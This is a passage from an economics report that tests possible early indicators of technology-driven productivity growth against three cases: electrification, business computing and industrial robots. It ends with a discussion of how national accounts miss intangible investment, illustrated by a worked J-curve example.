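Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th percentile. By 1900, being near hydropower had raised productivity in the more power-intensive industry by 4 percent relative to the other. By 1920 the figure was about 11 percent, and it stayed there until 1940. The places that later had hydropower showed no such advantage in 1880.

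The reorganization was also fast. Within about ten years, the affected industries had more capital per worker, a larger share of low-skilled production workers, a smaller share of craftsmen and a wider variety of occupations. One of the earliest cases was a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, that began using hydroelectric power in 1894. General Electric had to design new motors for it, reportedly at least six times as powerful as any it had built before, yet the mill ran successfully.

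When the researchers compared industries without considering location, the gains did not appear until 1930. So the national delay did occur, and the dispute is about its cause.

The study's result for 1900 is its least secure. Motors made up less than 5 percent of drive capacity nationally that year, and the researchers have figures on electricity use by industry and city only for 1920. Their main measure of access comes from a map of power plants in 1912, some of which may not have been running in 1900. Using only the plants that existed in 1900 made the estimates much noisier, though the researchers still found gains by 1920. The study also measures output per worker, which can rise without any change in TFP if workers have more machinery.

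Damron's study avoids the last problem and looks at individual factories. It follows 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. For the years with output data, it compares each mill before and after it electrified with mills that did not electrify at the same time:

productivity of mill i in year t = α + β × (1 if the mill is electrified, 0 if not) + mill effect + year effect + error

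The mill effect matters because a well-managed mill might have been both more productive and quicker to buy motors. Output per worker rose by about 10 percent after electrification, and TFP by about 9 percent. Electrified mills had more spindles and horsepower per worker, but this explains little of the gain. Damron infers that most of it came from reorganization, which the reports don't show directly because they contain no floor plans.

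A comparison of partial and full electrification supports it. Mills that used only electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1 percent more, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison does not control for fixed differences between mills, so better-run mills may have been the ones that converted completely. Even so, it shows how adoption figures can mislead, because a forecaster counting every mill with electric power would have included the mixed mills, which were about 29 percent of electrified mills.

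Damron finds evidence for both explanations of the delay. In other industries, factories within 30 km of a hydropower plant were more likely to electrify, which supports Fiszbein and colleagues' explanation. But mills that ran on cheap water power switched more slowly than those on steam, and established mills lagged behind new ones, which fits David's.

Cheap supply and old equipment therefore both mattered. A forecaster should watch the price and reach of the technology when access is the constraint, but spending on redesign is more informative when the constraint is old equipment and habits. By 1915 American electrification was moving from the first situation to the second, at least where utilities had reached.

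The new estimates also leave most of the 1920s surge unexplained. Motors' share of drive capacity rose by another 25 percentage points between 1919 and 1929. If factories everywhere had gained what the North Carolina mills did, this would have raised manufacturing TFP by roughly 0.25 × 9%, or about 2 percent, over a decade in which it rose by 76 percent. The calculation is crude, because gains in other industries seem to have been larger and a comparison between mills misses any improvement that reached all of them at once. But correcting for these problems is unlikely to close the gap, so early local gains are compatible with a much larger change that came later.

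### The labour market changed at the same time

Part of the remaining growth came from changes in the labor market. David and Wright point out that more than a million Europeans a year arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this flow, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 ended it. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to the general price level, was 50 to 70 percent higher than it had been ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often.

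David and Wright regard this as largely independent of electricity, although the two reinforced each other. A plant with a continuous flow of work was more vulnerable to disruption, so it benefited more from reliable long-term employees. Workers who controlled individually powered machines also had more room to specialize and use judgment. Capital productivity rose most in the industries that had electrified furthest, and this correlation strengthened during the decade. Higher wages affected every industry, so the correlation is some evidence that electricity contributed.

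Management was also changing. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, cites the historian Alfred Chandler on the rise of large companies run by salaried managers, who could coordinate the flow of goods better than the market did. In five years Ford cut its inventories by more than $200 million and shortened the time from ore at the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4.

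Growth-accounting studies cited by Damron attribute between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing TFP from 1919 to 1929 to electrification. With TFP growing at a little over 5 percent a year, that comes to roughly 1.3 to 2.5 points a year, which is more than the sector's entire TFP growth before 1919. A forecaster who used the utilities as an indicator in 1915 would have correctly expected an acceleration, but probably one less than half as large as what happened. The electricity figures could not have shown that a war was about to cut off immigration.

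## Testing the indicators on business computing

American businesses bought computers for about forty years before their productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. The evidence is better than for electrification because economists studied individual firms while they were reorganizing. The period also includes an investment boom that ended in a crash.

### The Solow paradox and the acceleration

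In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics", which economists now call the Solow paradox. Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite the example of service companies, which raised their computer investment per white-collar worker by several hundred percent between 1977 and 1989, while output per worker did not discernibly rise.

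The official figures for American business, in percent a year, show how long the paradox lasted. The last three columns add up to the growth in output per hour, apart from rounding.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP | More capital per hour | More skilled workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
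| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Growth nearly doubled after 1997, rising by 1.6 percentage points. TFP accounted for 1.0 point of the increase, and additional capital, including computers, accounted for most of the rest. Economists usually date the acceleration from 1995 or 1996, since annual growth was 0.7 percent in 1994 and passed 2 percent in 1996.

The faster productivity growth that began in 1995 lasted about ten years. According to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017), business output in 2015 would have been $2.9 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace. Gordon and Sayed (2024) found that growth averaged only 1.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2019, the slowest of any decade on record.

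Some of the acceleration came from making computers, which requires no change in how other industries work, so a forecaster looking for reorganization has to set that part aside. American spending on computer hardware was about 1.4 percent of GDP in 1997, and the price of a given amount of computing was falling by about 25 percent a year. Spending the same share of GDP every year would therefore have added about 1.4% × 25%, or 0.35 percentage points, to annual growth. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* attributes a third of TFP growth in the 1980s to computer makers, which produced less than 3 percent of private GDP.

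### Evidence from individual firms

Gains from computers were visible inside firms before they appeared in national figures. Brynjolfsson and Hitt review studies of more than 300 large American firms from 1988 to 1992, which estimated how output varied with computers after allowing for other capital and labour. A dollar's worth of computers usually added more than 60 cents a year to output, while owning it cost about 42 cents a year. If computers were the whole investment, firms should have kept buying them until the gap closed. The gap probably remained because firms also had to pay for training and new procedures, which the studies did not count.

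In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) studied how long the gains took at 527 large firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in a firm's computers with changes in its productivity over one year and over five to seven years. Over one year, computers earned an ordinary return. Over the longer periods, their contribution was up to five times as large, which is consistent with firms buying computers first and reorganizing later. Part of the difference may be statistical, because a firm's stock of computers changes little in one year, so errors in the data hide more of the effect.

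In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt combined data on computers and output with a survey of about 400 large firms to find out what the firms were changing. They first found that firms with more computers also gave more authority to individuals and teams, employed more educated workers and screened applicants more for education.

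They then checked whether combining computers with decentralization raised output. In an earlier version of the analysis, the same percentage increase in computers raised output by 13 percent more at decentralized firms than at the median firm. Decentralized firms also invested 10 percent more in computers, as expected if computers and decentralization are complements. Reverse causation is still a concern, since another study found that plants with advanced manufacturing technology were mostly already more productive before they installed it.

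A yearly survey of this kind would have been an excellent indicator because it would have measured changes in work directly. Nobody ran one, so a forecaster could not have seen decentralization spreading.

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, studied why users were slow to change even when an attractive technology was on sale. In the late 1980s firms began to replace mainframes with client/server systems, which split a large system's work between desktop computers and more powerful central machines. Mainframe makers' sales, profits and market value soon fell sharply, and technologists predicted a fairly quick switch.

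The researchers followed 12,545 American computing sites, close to 60 percent of all large users, through 1994. As client/server systems spread, mainframe capacity kept growing, but more slowly than before. They compared two theories about which sites would switch first. If the appeal of the new systems drove the change, the most complex sites should have switched first, because they were the unhappiest with mainframes. If users had to invent new ways of working, those sites should have switched last.

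The evidence supported the second theory. It went against two popular explanations for the delay, that vendors had locked customers in and that computing departments had obstructed the change. Investors in mainframe makers were right about the direction of change, but they reacted years before most customers had finished reorganizing.

### What a company-wide software project buys

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software forces a firm to redesign its processes, because departments that share a system have to work in compatible ways. When a salesperson enters an order, the software can change the production plan, update the stock records and issue an invoice. This only works if the factory, the warehouse and the accounts office define an order in the same way.

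Computerworld itemizes what the average $20.5 million project bought besides hardware and licences. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) gives percentages for a typical $15 million project. The table converts both to millions of dollars. The first column adds up to slightly more than the published total.

| Where the money went | $20.5 million project | $15 million project |
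|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Software | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Consulting, process redesign and pilots | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Training, staff and rollout | 7.5 | 1.5 |

For every dollar of hardware and software, firms spent about $2.30 to $4.20 on everything else. Installation took 21 months on average, and firms reported the first benefits after 31 months.

Hitt and colleagues also had the licence records of SAP, the largest vendor, from 1986 to 1998, and matched them to the accounts of about 350 firms that had bought its software. Productivity was 3.6 percent higher during installation than before it, then fell by 4.7 percent once the system was complete. The productivity J-curve predicts a dip during the heaviest spending, but here the dip came afterward. Some of the redesign may have raised productivity before the software was finished. Both estimates are statistically uncertain, and the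 data end too soon to show the long-run effect.

Productivity varied more clearly with which parts of the software firms installed. Firms that used it only for manufacturing and finance were no more productive than firms without it. Those that added project management were about 4 percent more productive, and those that added human resources instead were about 8 percent more productive. One possible reason is that firms that bought the human resources part were also changing how they hired and managed people.

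ERP spending does well on two of the five tests for an indicator: it is specific to redesign and too expensive to undertake for show. It does worse on false alarms. Hitt and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 90 percent of projects finished late or over budget. FoxMeyer, a $7 billion company that had planned to spend $65 million on its system, went bankrupt and named the software as one of the reasons. Many firms also replaced old systems in the late 1990s because they feared date errors in the year 2000, whether or not they wanted to change how they worked.

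ERP spending also came too late to predict the start of the acceleration. If the benefits took 31 months to arrive, only projects that began before mid-1993 could have raised productivity by the end of 1995, and probably few firms had begun by then. Spending in the late 1990s fits better with the growth of the early 2000s.

### Why some industries gained and others did not

Wholesale and retail trade were among the American industries where productivity rose sharply after 1995. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe changes there that began years earlier. Makers of soap and other packaged goods used to offer retailers temporary discounts, so retailers bought far more than they needed during a promotion and little afterwards. Factories faced large swings in orders that had little to do with how much soap people used.

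Procter & Gamble arranged for shops' checkout scanners to send it sales data directly, then restocked the shops daily and replaced most promotions with steady low prices. Scanners alone would not have achieved this, because both sides had to give up the discounts they had built their buying and selling around, and retailers had to let a supplier help decide what to stock.

Britain is a useful comparison because it had access to the same technology. *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth* (Basu, Fernald and colleagues, 2004) divided each economy into industries that produced information technology and industries that used it. The figures are TFP growth in percent a year.

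| | 1990–95 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| US producers | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| US users | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| UK producers | 3.9 | 10.8 |
| UK users | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Productivity growth sped up among producers in both countries, but among users only in the United States. Users made up about 95 percent of the American economy and their growth rose by 0.9 points, so they contributed about 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.86 points, of its 1.2-point acceleration. In Britain, productivity in wholesale and retail trade fell.

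Basu and colleagues suggested that American firms had invested in reorganization first and were already benefiting, while British firms were still reorganizing. If so, TFP should have accelerated most in the industries that had bought the most computers and communications equipment in the past. In the United States, it did accelerate most in industries whose stock of this equipment had grown fastest in the 1980s and early 1990s. Among industries with similar past growth, those adding equipment fastest in the late 1990s tended to see less acceleration, as they would if reorganization was taking up their workers' time.

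The test failed in Britain, where an industry's past equipment growth did not predict its later TFP growth. The economist Olivier Blanchard, in a comment published with the paper, concluded that the question remained unresolved and doubted how well established the basic facts were. Other estimates of the acceleration among American users ranged from roughly zero to 1 point, partly because the split between producers and users depends on how statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. Blanchard also put the standard deviation of a British five-year average at about 0.8 points, so the British decline of 1.6 points between two such averages could be partly chance.

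Basu and colleagues tentatively predicted that British TFP growth could accelerate over the next decade, but it did not. The 2008 financial crisis makes this an unfair test, but it is one of the few times economists have used complementary investment to make a forecast.

The British shops may have lacked a different complement. British planning laws restricted the very large stores that were spreading in the United States. The researchers doubted that smaller shops had less use for computerized stock control, but thought the laws might have protected existing retailers from new competitors and so given them less reason to invest. If so, a forecaster who counted only spending inside firms would have missed the constraint.

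### Forecasting from 1985, 1993 and 1999

Suppose forecasters in 1985, 1993 and 1999 wanted to know whether computers were about to raise productivity across the economy.

| Indicator | 1985 | 1993 | 1999 | Timing relative to the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer spending | Rising fast | Rising fast | Rising fast | Rose for decades, so gave no date |
| Returns to computers inside firms | Little evidence | First signs of high returns | Evidence that decentralized firms gain more | Led, but publication took up most of the lead |
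| Company-wide software projects | Rare | Few | $17.2 billion in vendor revenue the year before | Coincided or lagged |
| Technology share prices | No boom | No boom | Close to their peak | Lagged by about five years |

The 1985 forecaster could easily have followed computer spending, but it would have been misleading. Suppose the signal is fast growth in computer investment and the event is an acceleration that starts within five years. Of the 18 years from 1977 to 1994, the last five came within five years of the 1995 acceleration and the first 13 did not. Computer investment grew fast in all 18 years, so the signal's likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not have changed anyone's forecast. Computer prices have the same problem as a signal, because they fell by more than 17 percent a year on average from 1975 to 1996.

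In 1993 the best evidence was the high return to computers inside large firms, which suggested that something other than the machines was creating value. This would have justified a higher probability of a productivity acceleration, but it gave little indication of when one would begin. The studies used data up to 1992 but did not appear in journals and books until around 1995 and 1996, when the acceleration was beginning, so a forecaster would have needed to read early drafts.

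The forecaster might also have tracked the fashion for "re-engineering", which began around 1990 with the slogan "Don't Automate, Obliterate". Its popularity was weak evidence, because executives could repeat the slogan without reorganizing anything.

Knowing about complements could lead a forecaster to overestimate the delay before large productivity gains. In 1996 Stanford News reported Bresnahan's view that people would need longer to find the most productive uses of computers than they had needed for electricity, because white-collar work is more varied than factory work. Productivity growth passed 2 percent that year. Bresnahan may still have been right about the best uses, but a forecaster who relied on his view to date the first large gains would have missed them.

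By 1999 every indicator was positive, and productivity was growing by 3.8 percent a year. Software licences made up about 16 percent of a project's cost, so the $17.2 billion that ERP vendors earned from licences and maintenance in 1998 implies total spending of up to $107 billion, including about $75 billion on consulting, redesign and training. The true figure was lower because some of the revenue came from maintaining existing systems. A forecaster in 1999 would have been right that a transformation was under way, but might well have expected it to last much longer than the five or six more years it did.

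### The dot-com and fibre boom

Investors in 1999 expected much more than the acceleration that had already begun. The Nasdaq Composite, a stock index with many technology companies, rose about fivefold between mid-1995 and March 2000, then lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002.

Telecommunications companies were meanwhile laying optical fibre across the United States, encouraged by a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic was in fact roughly doubling each year, which amounts to eightfold growth in three years. The claimed rate would have produced nearly 2,000-fold growth over the same period. Much of the fibre lay unused for years, and the carriers Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

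Fibre passes the test of cost, because laying cable across a continent is too expensive to do for show. It fails on specificity, because the suppliers who paid for it were guessing at demand, and a carrier can finish its network before any customer has changed how it works. During electrification, the share of factory motors that ran on purchased power was informative because it measured what customers used. The equivalent in 1999 would have been the share of fibre carrying traffic. Forecasters face the same problem of specificity with today's spending on data centres.

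Share prices were misleading for a similar reason. Economists can sometimes use a company's market value to estimate its hidden assets, but prices in 1999 also reflected investors' hopes for companies that had few customers and no established operations to reorganize.

The crash was also a poor signal, because the acceleration did not end with it. Output per hour grew by 4.3 percent in 2002 and 3.8 percent in 2003. Earlier reorganization was probably still raising productivity. Firms may also have cut spending on new projects and moved staff back to ordinary work, which raises measured productivity for a while even if nothing else has improved. Growth then fell to 1.1 percent in 2006.

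Economists still disagree about why the acceleration ended. One possibility is that redesigning a process gives a one-time gain. A retailer that reorganizes its warehouses raises their output per hour, but it can't repeat the same gain the next year. Productivity growth across an industry therefore slows once most firms have made the change. To predict the slowdown, a forecaster in 1999 would have needed to know how many firms had yet to reorganize, but nobody was tracking that number.

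## Testing the indicators on industrial robots

Factories have used industrial robots since the 1960s, and firms that install them usually spend more on the surrounding work than on the machines. Many of these firms have gained a lot, but robots have never set off an economy-wide acceleration like those in the United States in the 1920s and late 1990s. Robots are therefore a rare case in which forecasters can see how an indicator behaves when heavy complementary investment changes some industries but little else.

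### Why the robot is the smaller part of the cost

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that can do several kinds of manual work, such as welding, painting or packing, without an operator. It can't do any of this work as delivered. Someone has to design a gripper or welding gun for the part it will handle or weld, and fixtures that hold every part in the same position. The arm needs fencing, and sensors that stop it when a person comes near. Engineers have to program it and connect it to the neighbouring machines, which may have to move to make room. Engineers call the finished installation a robot cell, and many manufacturers hire a specialist firm, a system integrator, to design and install it.

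*Guidelines for accurate budgeting for industrial robot systems* (Soska, 2010) provides the best itemized budget. Soska, who had worked with robots for more than 36 years, gives a rule of thumb that the robot makes up about 25 percent of the total cost. An $80,000 robot might need another $200,000 of spending before it works in production. One aerospace company paid $400,000 for a system built around a $100,000 robot, and the cost was that low only because the company shared engineering, tooling and software work with its partners. Soska's worksheets include technical drawings, training for maintenance staff, new foundations and moving existing equipment. They omit the output a factory loses while its production line is stopped, so the true share of complementary costs may be higher.

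Other estimates of integration costs differ. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, cite Leigh and Kraft in putting integrators' services at about two-thirds of the cost of robots. But a pre-publication copy of Leigh and Kraft's *Emerging Robotic Regions* gives a lower estimate: installing and programming a robot adds 40 to 150 percent to its price. Sales figures allow a rough check. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a world market of about $26 billion in 2012 for robots, software, peripherals and engineering combined. Leigh and Kraft report 2013 sales of $9.5 billion for industrial robots alone.

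| Basis of the estimate | Robot's share of total cost |
|---|---|
| Soska's rule of thumb | 25% |
| Soska's $80,000 robot | 29% |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo's two-thirds for integrators | At most 33% |
| World sales, 2012 and 2013 | About 37% |
| Leigh and Kraft's 40 to 150 percent | 40–71% |

The last row leaves out tooling, fencing and training, which probably explains much of the gap. For a complete cell, a robot share of 25 to 40 percent of the total cost seems reasonable. At 25 percent, halving the price of the robot lowers the cost of the cell by only 12.5 percent, so robot prices are a poor guide to how fast firms will install robots.

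Spending on complements can exceed spending on the technology itself and still be a small share of the economy. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the world's yearly robot installations at $16.7 billion. If that covers the robots alone, the complements cost another $25 billion to $50 billion, or at most about 0.05 percent of world output. By comparison, American spending on computer hardware, excluding complements, was about 1.4 percent of GDP in 1997.

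### What firms and countries gained

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, used a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, which asked whether each firm used robots. Firms that adopted robots were already larger and more productive, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers therefore compared changes over time at adopters and non-adopters, giving more weight to the non-adopters that had looked most likely to buy robots. Adopters raised their output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and their employment by about 10 percent. Their labour costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points as a share of the value of their output.

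Part of this gain came at the expense of competitors. Where firms with robots made half of an industry's sales, firms without them lost about 10 percent of their jobs. TFP rose slightly, and only at adopters that exported, which suggests that a robot cell pays off mainly when a firm can sell much more of the same product.

The survey also shows that spending on machinery rose in the years before a firm first used robots and then fell back, while changes in how the firm organized its work came afterwards. A forecaster counting robot purchases would therefore have seen them before most of the reorganization. The investment did not guarantee success, since 177 of the 644 firms that adopted robots (27 percent) later gave them up. Smaller firms were somewhat more likely to do so.

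*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) looks for effects on whole countries. The data, described in *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, cover robot use and economic performance in 14 industries, mostly manufacturing, in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. Because industries that are growing for other reasons may also buy more robots, Graetz and Michaels relied on differences in how well robots suited the tasks each industry needed done. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and also raised total factor productivity. In an earlier version of the paper, they found no significant effect on total hours worked, but some evidence of fewer hours for low- and middle-skilled workers.

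Robots' contribution of 0.36 points is substantial, or 15 percent of these economies' productivity growth according to Koch and colleagues. But the estimate may be too high. If the gains came from industries that produce a fifth of output, robots alone would have had to raise annual productivity growth in those industries by 1.8 points. Even if the estimate is right, it is less than a quarter of the 1.6-point rise in American business productivity growth between 1981–97 and 1997–2005. Robots could therefore have contributed this much without a noticeable change in the national trend.

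Acemoglu and Restrepo studied American commuting zones, which are areas where most residents also work, from 1990 to 2007. They had no count of robots by place, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries:

exposure of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of the area's jobs) × (robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

For the second term, they used robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States, which removes any reason for buying robots that was specific to the United States. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the local population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent. The national effects were about half as large, at 0.2 points and 0.42 percent, because other areas gained from cheaper goods. The most exposed areas had followed a similar path to other areas before 1990,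 which makes it less likely that they were already in decline.

These job losses are compatible with the job gains at Spanish adopters, since an area's total includes the firms that lost business. They also show that a technology can seriously disrupt some towns without transforming the country.

### Where the robots went

Acemoglu and Restrepo report that car makers had 38 percent of all robots and electronics makers another 15 percent. Robots within the United States were clustered just as strongly by place. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2018 Census Bureau survey that asked roughly 35,000 plants how many robots they had. The tenth of urban areas with the most robots held over 77 percent of them, and half of all areas had almost none.

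The mix of industries explains only part of this. Among states that make cars and other transport equipment, under 1 percent of plants had robots in the quarter of states with the lowest use, compared with 39 percent in the quarter with the highest use. The exposure formula assumes that an industry's robots are spread across the country in proportion to its jobs, so it gives only a rough idea of where they are.

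Diffusion is sectoral when firms in a few industries redesign their work around a technology, and general when firms in most industries do. Robot diffusion probably stayed sectoral because firms have to pay for most of the complements again for each new task. Soska warned that robots work well only where parts arrive in a consistent position and the process doesn't vary, while people can adapt as they go. A car plant that makes the same weld millions of times can spread the cost of programming over all of them, but a workshop that makes fifty of each item has to recover it from those fifty.

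Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, put this into a model in which automation carries a fixed cost and saves money in proportion to sales. In simplified form, a firm automates if

annual sales × share of sales saved > yearly cost of the robot cell

As an illustration, if a $400,000 robot cell lasts eight years and saves 1 percent of sales, the firm needs sales of at least $5 million a year to break even. In the model, integrators lower the fixed cost but charge a margin, so they mainly help medium-sized firms, while the largest firms do better buying robots directly.

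Robot sales are still growing quickly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024, and that the number in use reached 5 million. China accounted for 354,000 of the year's installations, or 59 percent, up from 54 percent in 2024 according to the Federation's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The United States came second with almost 38,500. The Federation expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

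### Integrator capacity as a signal

Integrators look like a promising indicator. Customers hire them to change production lines, so their growth should be a more specific sign of redesign than robot sales are. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American urban areas with at least one integrator were 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be "robot hubs", where plants use robots far more than is normal for their industries. The comparison covers a single year, and integrators may well have set up where the customers already were.

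Hungary has better data because its tax records show which firms buy from which. Békés and colleagues found that 95 percent of the firms that adopted robots went through an integrator. Between 2015 and 2021, the number of integrators rose by 32 percent, from 234 to 309, while the number of firms buying from them each year rose by 82 percent, from 1,766 to 3,216. The average number of customers per integrator rose from about 7.5 to more than 10. The number of integrators therefore didn't grow ahead of demand, although integrators may have hired staff ahead of it.

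Few other countries could produce such figures. Official American statistics don't separate robotics firms from other machinery businesses, so in 2015 Leigh and Kraft built their own list of 856 firms by checking company websites one at a time. *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year…* (Stieler, 2026) describes a consultancy's database of 4,296 companies in 64 countries that install or distribute robots. It has 441 entries for China, but Stieler believes the country has thousands of integrators.

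Even a perfect count of integrators would not have shown whether change was sectoral or general, because their number would grow in both cases. Their location was more informative. Leigh and Kraft found the strongest cluster of robotics firms around the Great Lakes, near the makers of cars, metal and machinery. A forecaster who saw that map in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that integrators were still serving the same few industries.

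### Adoption outside cars and electronics

A technology that is becoming general should spread beyond its early users, and robots seemed to do so in Spain. The share of manufacturers with robots rose from about 6 percent in 1990 to more than 20 percent in 2014. By then, about a fifth or more of firms used robots in 11 of 20 industries, including drinks, plastics and furniture. Koch and colleagues cite research showing that Spanish total factor productivity fell between 1995 and 2007, although the spread of robots would probably have led an observer to expect a general acceleration. In Koch and colleagues' own sample, most of the decline came from firms without robots.

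The share of firms using robots was misleading because a firm with one robot counted the same as a firm with a thousand. Furniture ranked second in 2014, with 32 percent of firms using robots, but furniture makers had at most 419 robots between them, while car makers had 14,179.

The share of robots outside the two leading industries is a steadier indicator. It was 47 percent in Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures. For China in 2025, Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports 96,400 new robots in electronics and 78,900 in cars, leaving 50 percent for all other industries. The two shares are not strictly comparable, since one covers robots in use and the other a year's installations in a different country. Still, they do not suggest a broad shift, and metal and machinery firms installed 78,700 of the remaining Chinese robots. A forecaster who used this share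 would have avoided the false alarm in Spain.

There are some recent signs of wider use. The International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) attributes the American recovery in 2025 to the food industry and buyers outside manufacturing, although car makers still installed 13,500 of about 38,000 robots. The Federation also reports that easier programming is lowering the cost of deployment. It represents the robot industry and has an interest in saying so, but the claim is worth checking because a fall in integration costs would remove the main obstacle to general diffusion.

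In Hungary, firms outside manufacturing already made 47 percent of purchases from integrators, but these made up only 35 percent of the total value. Some of these buyers were wholesalers, who may have been supplying factories.

A better measure would weight each industry by its size in the economy. American plants with robots employed 25.7 percent of manufacturing workers in 2019, but manufacturing had only about 8.5 percent of American jobs, so these plants employed about 2 percent of all workers. Manufacturing produces about a tenth of American output. If every factory had redesigned its lines around robots and raised its productivity growth by 2 percentage points, the national rate would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points.

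## Estimating the investment that official statistics miss

Official statistics leave out most complementary spending, so economists have estimated it indirectly. Forecasters need these estimates as a possible early signal of transformative deployment and to correct the productivity figures that would confirm it.

### What statisticians count as investment

GDP adds up the value that each firm adds, which is its output minus the goods and services it uses up. If the insurer buys a $1 million claims system that will last several years, statisticians record an investment, and GDP includes the value that the software company added. If the insurer instead pays consultants $1 million to redesign how claims move through the company, statisticians treat the fee as something the insurer used up. The consultants' value added rises by $1 million, the insurer's falls by $1 million, and GDP stays the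 same. If the insurer's own staff do the redesign, statisticians record no output from that work.

The usual classification of intangible investment comes from the economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel, who sorted it into three groups.

| Group | Type of spending | Treatment in national accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computerized information | Software | Investment |
| | Data | Mostly a running cost until countries adopt the 2025 revision |
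| Innovative property | Research and development, artistic originals | Investment |
| | Design, new financial products | Mostly a running cost |
| Economic competencies | Brands and market research | Running cost |
| | Staff training | Running cost |
| | Business processes and organizational structure | Running cost |

Most of what this report calls complementary investment is in the last two rows. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that software, research, design, marketing and other business processes together come to 10 to 15 percent of GDP. Software production and delivery make up about 4 percent of GDP in some economies.

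The United Nations revised its System of National Accounts, the international standard for these choices, in 2025, and it now treats data as a produced asset. Firms seldom sell their data, so statisticians will usually value it by adding up what it cost to produce. In a 2024 note on the proposals, the UN Statistics Division identified data and marketing assets as additions that might significantly affect GDP. Under the new rules, the insurer's work to reconcile its three databases could count as investment, but its work to decide which claims go to a person still would not.

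Countries will take years to adopt the revision, and each country's measured investment will rise when it does, even if no firm has changed its behaviour. Forecasters could easily mistake that rise for a sign of AI deployment. The figures are also published late. The OECD's 2026 review of investment in its mostly rich member countries stops at 2024, the latest year for which most of them had data.

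### How hidden investment distorts measured productivity

Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the two errors behind the productivity J-curve, missing output and missing inputs, as a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth ≈ (N ÷ Y) × growth of N − (R ÷ Y) × growth of S

Here N is hidden investment in a year, S is the stock of hidden assets, R is the income that S earns in a year, and Y is measured output. The first term is the missing output and the second is the missing input. The result is approximate because the formula divides by measured output, which is smaller than total output.

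N multiplied by its growth rate is just the change in N. If hidden assets earn a constant rate r, so that R = r × S, the formula becomes:

shortfall in measured growth ≈ (change in N − r × change in S) ÷ Y

Hidden spending lowers measured growth only when it increases by enough to outweigh the contribution of the assets that firms have already built.

### A ten-year example

In a hypothetical economy, output is constant at $1,000 billion and true TFP growth is 1 percent a year. Output would grow in practice, but holding it constant keeps the arithmetic simple. Firms start to redesign their work around a new technology, and their hidden investment rises by $10 billion a year for five years, then stays at $50 billion. Hidden assets earn 30 percent a year and lose 20 percent of their value, for a net return of 10 percent.

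In year five, hidden investment rises from $40 billion to $50 billion, and the stock at the start of the year is $29.5 billion larger than it was a year earlier. The shortfall is (10 − 0.3 × 29.5) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1 percentage points, so measured growth is 0.9 percent. The last column of the table shows the results if the spending is instead wasted and the assets earn nothing.

| Year | Hidden investment ($bn) | Hidden stock at start of year ($bn) | Measured TFP growth, useful assets | Measured TFP growth, wasted spending |
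|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 30 | 28 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 52 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 50 | 82 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 6 | 50 | 116 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 50 | 142 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 50 | 164 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 50 | 181 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50 | 195 | 1.4% | 1.0% |

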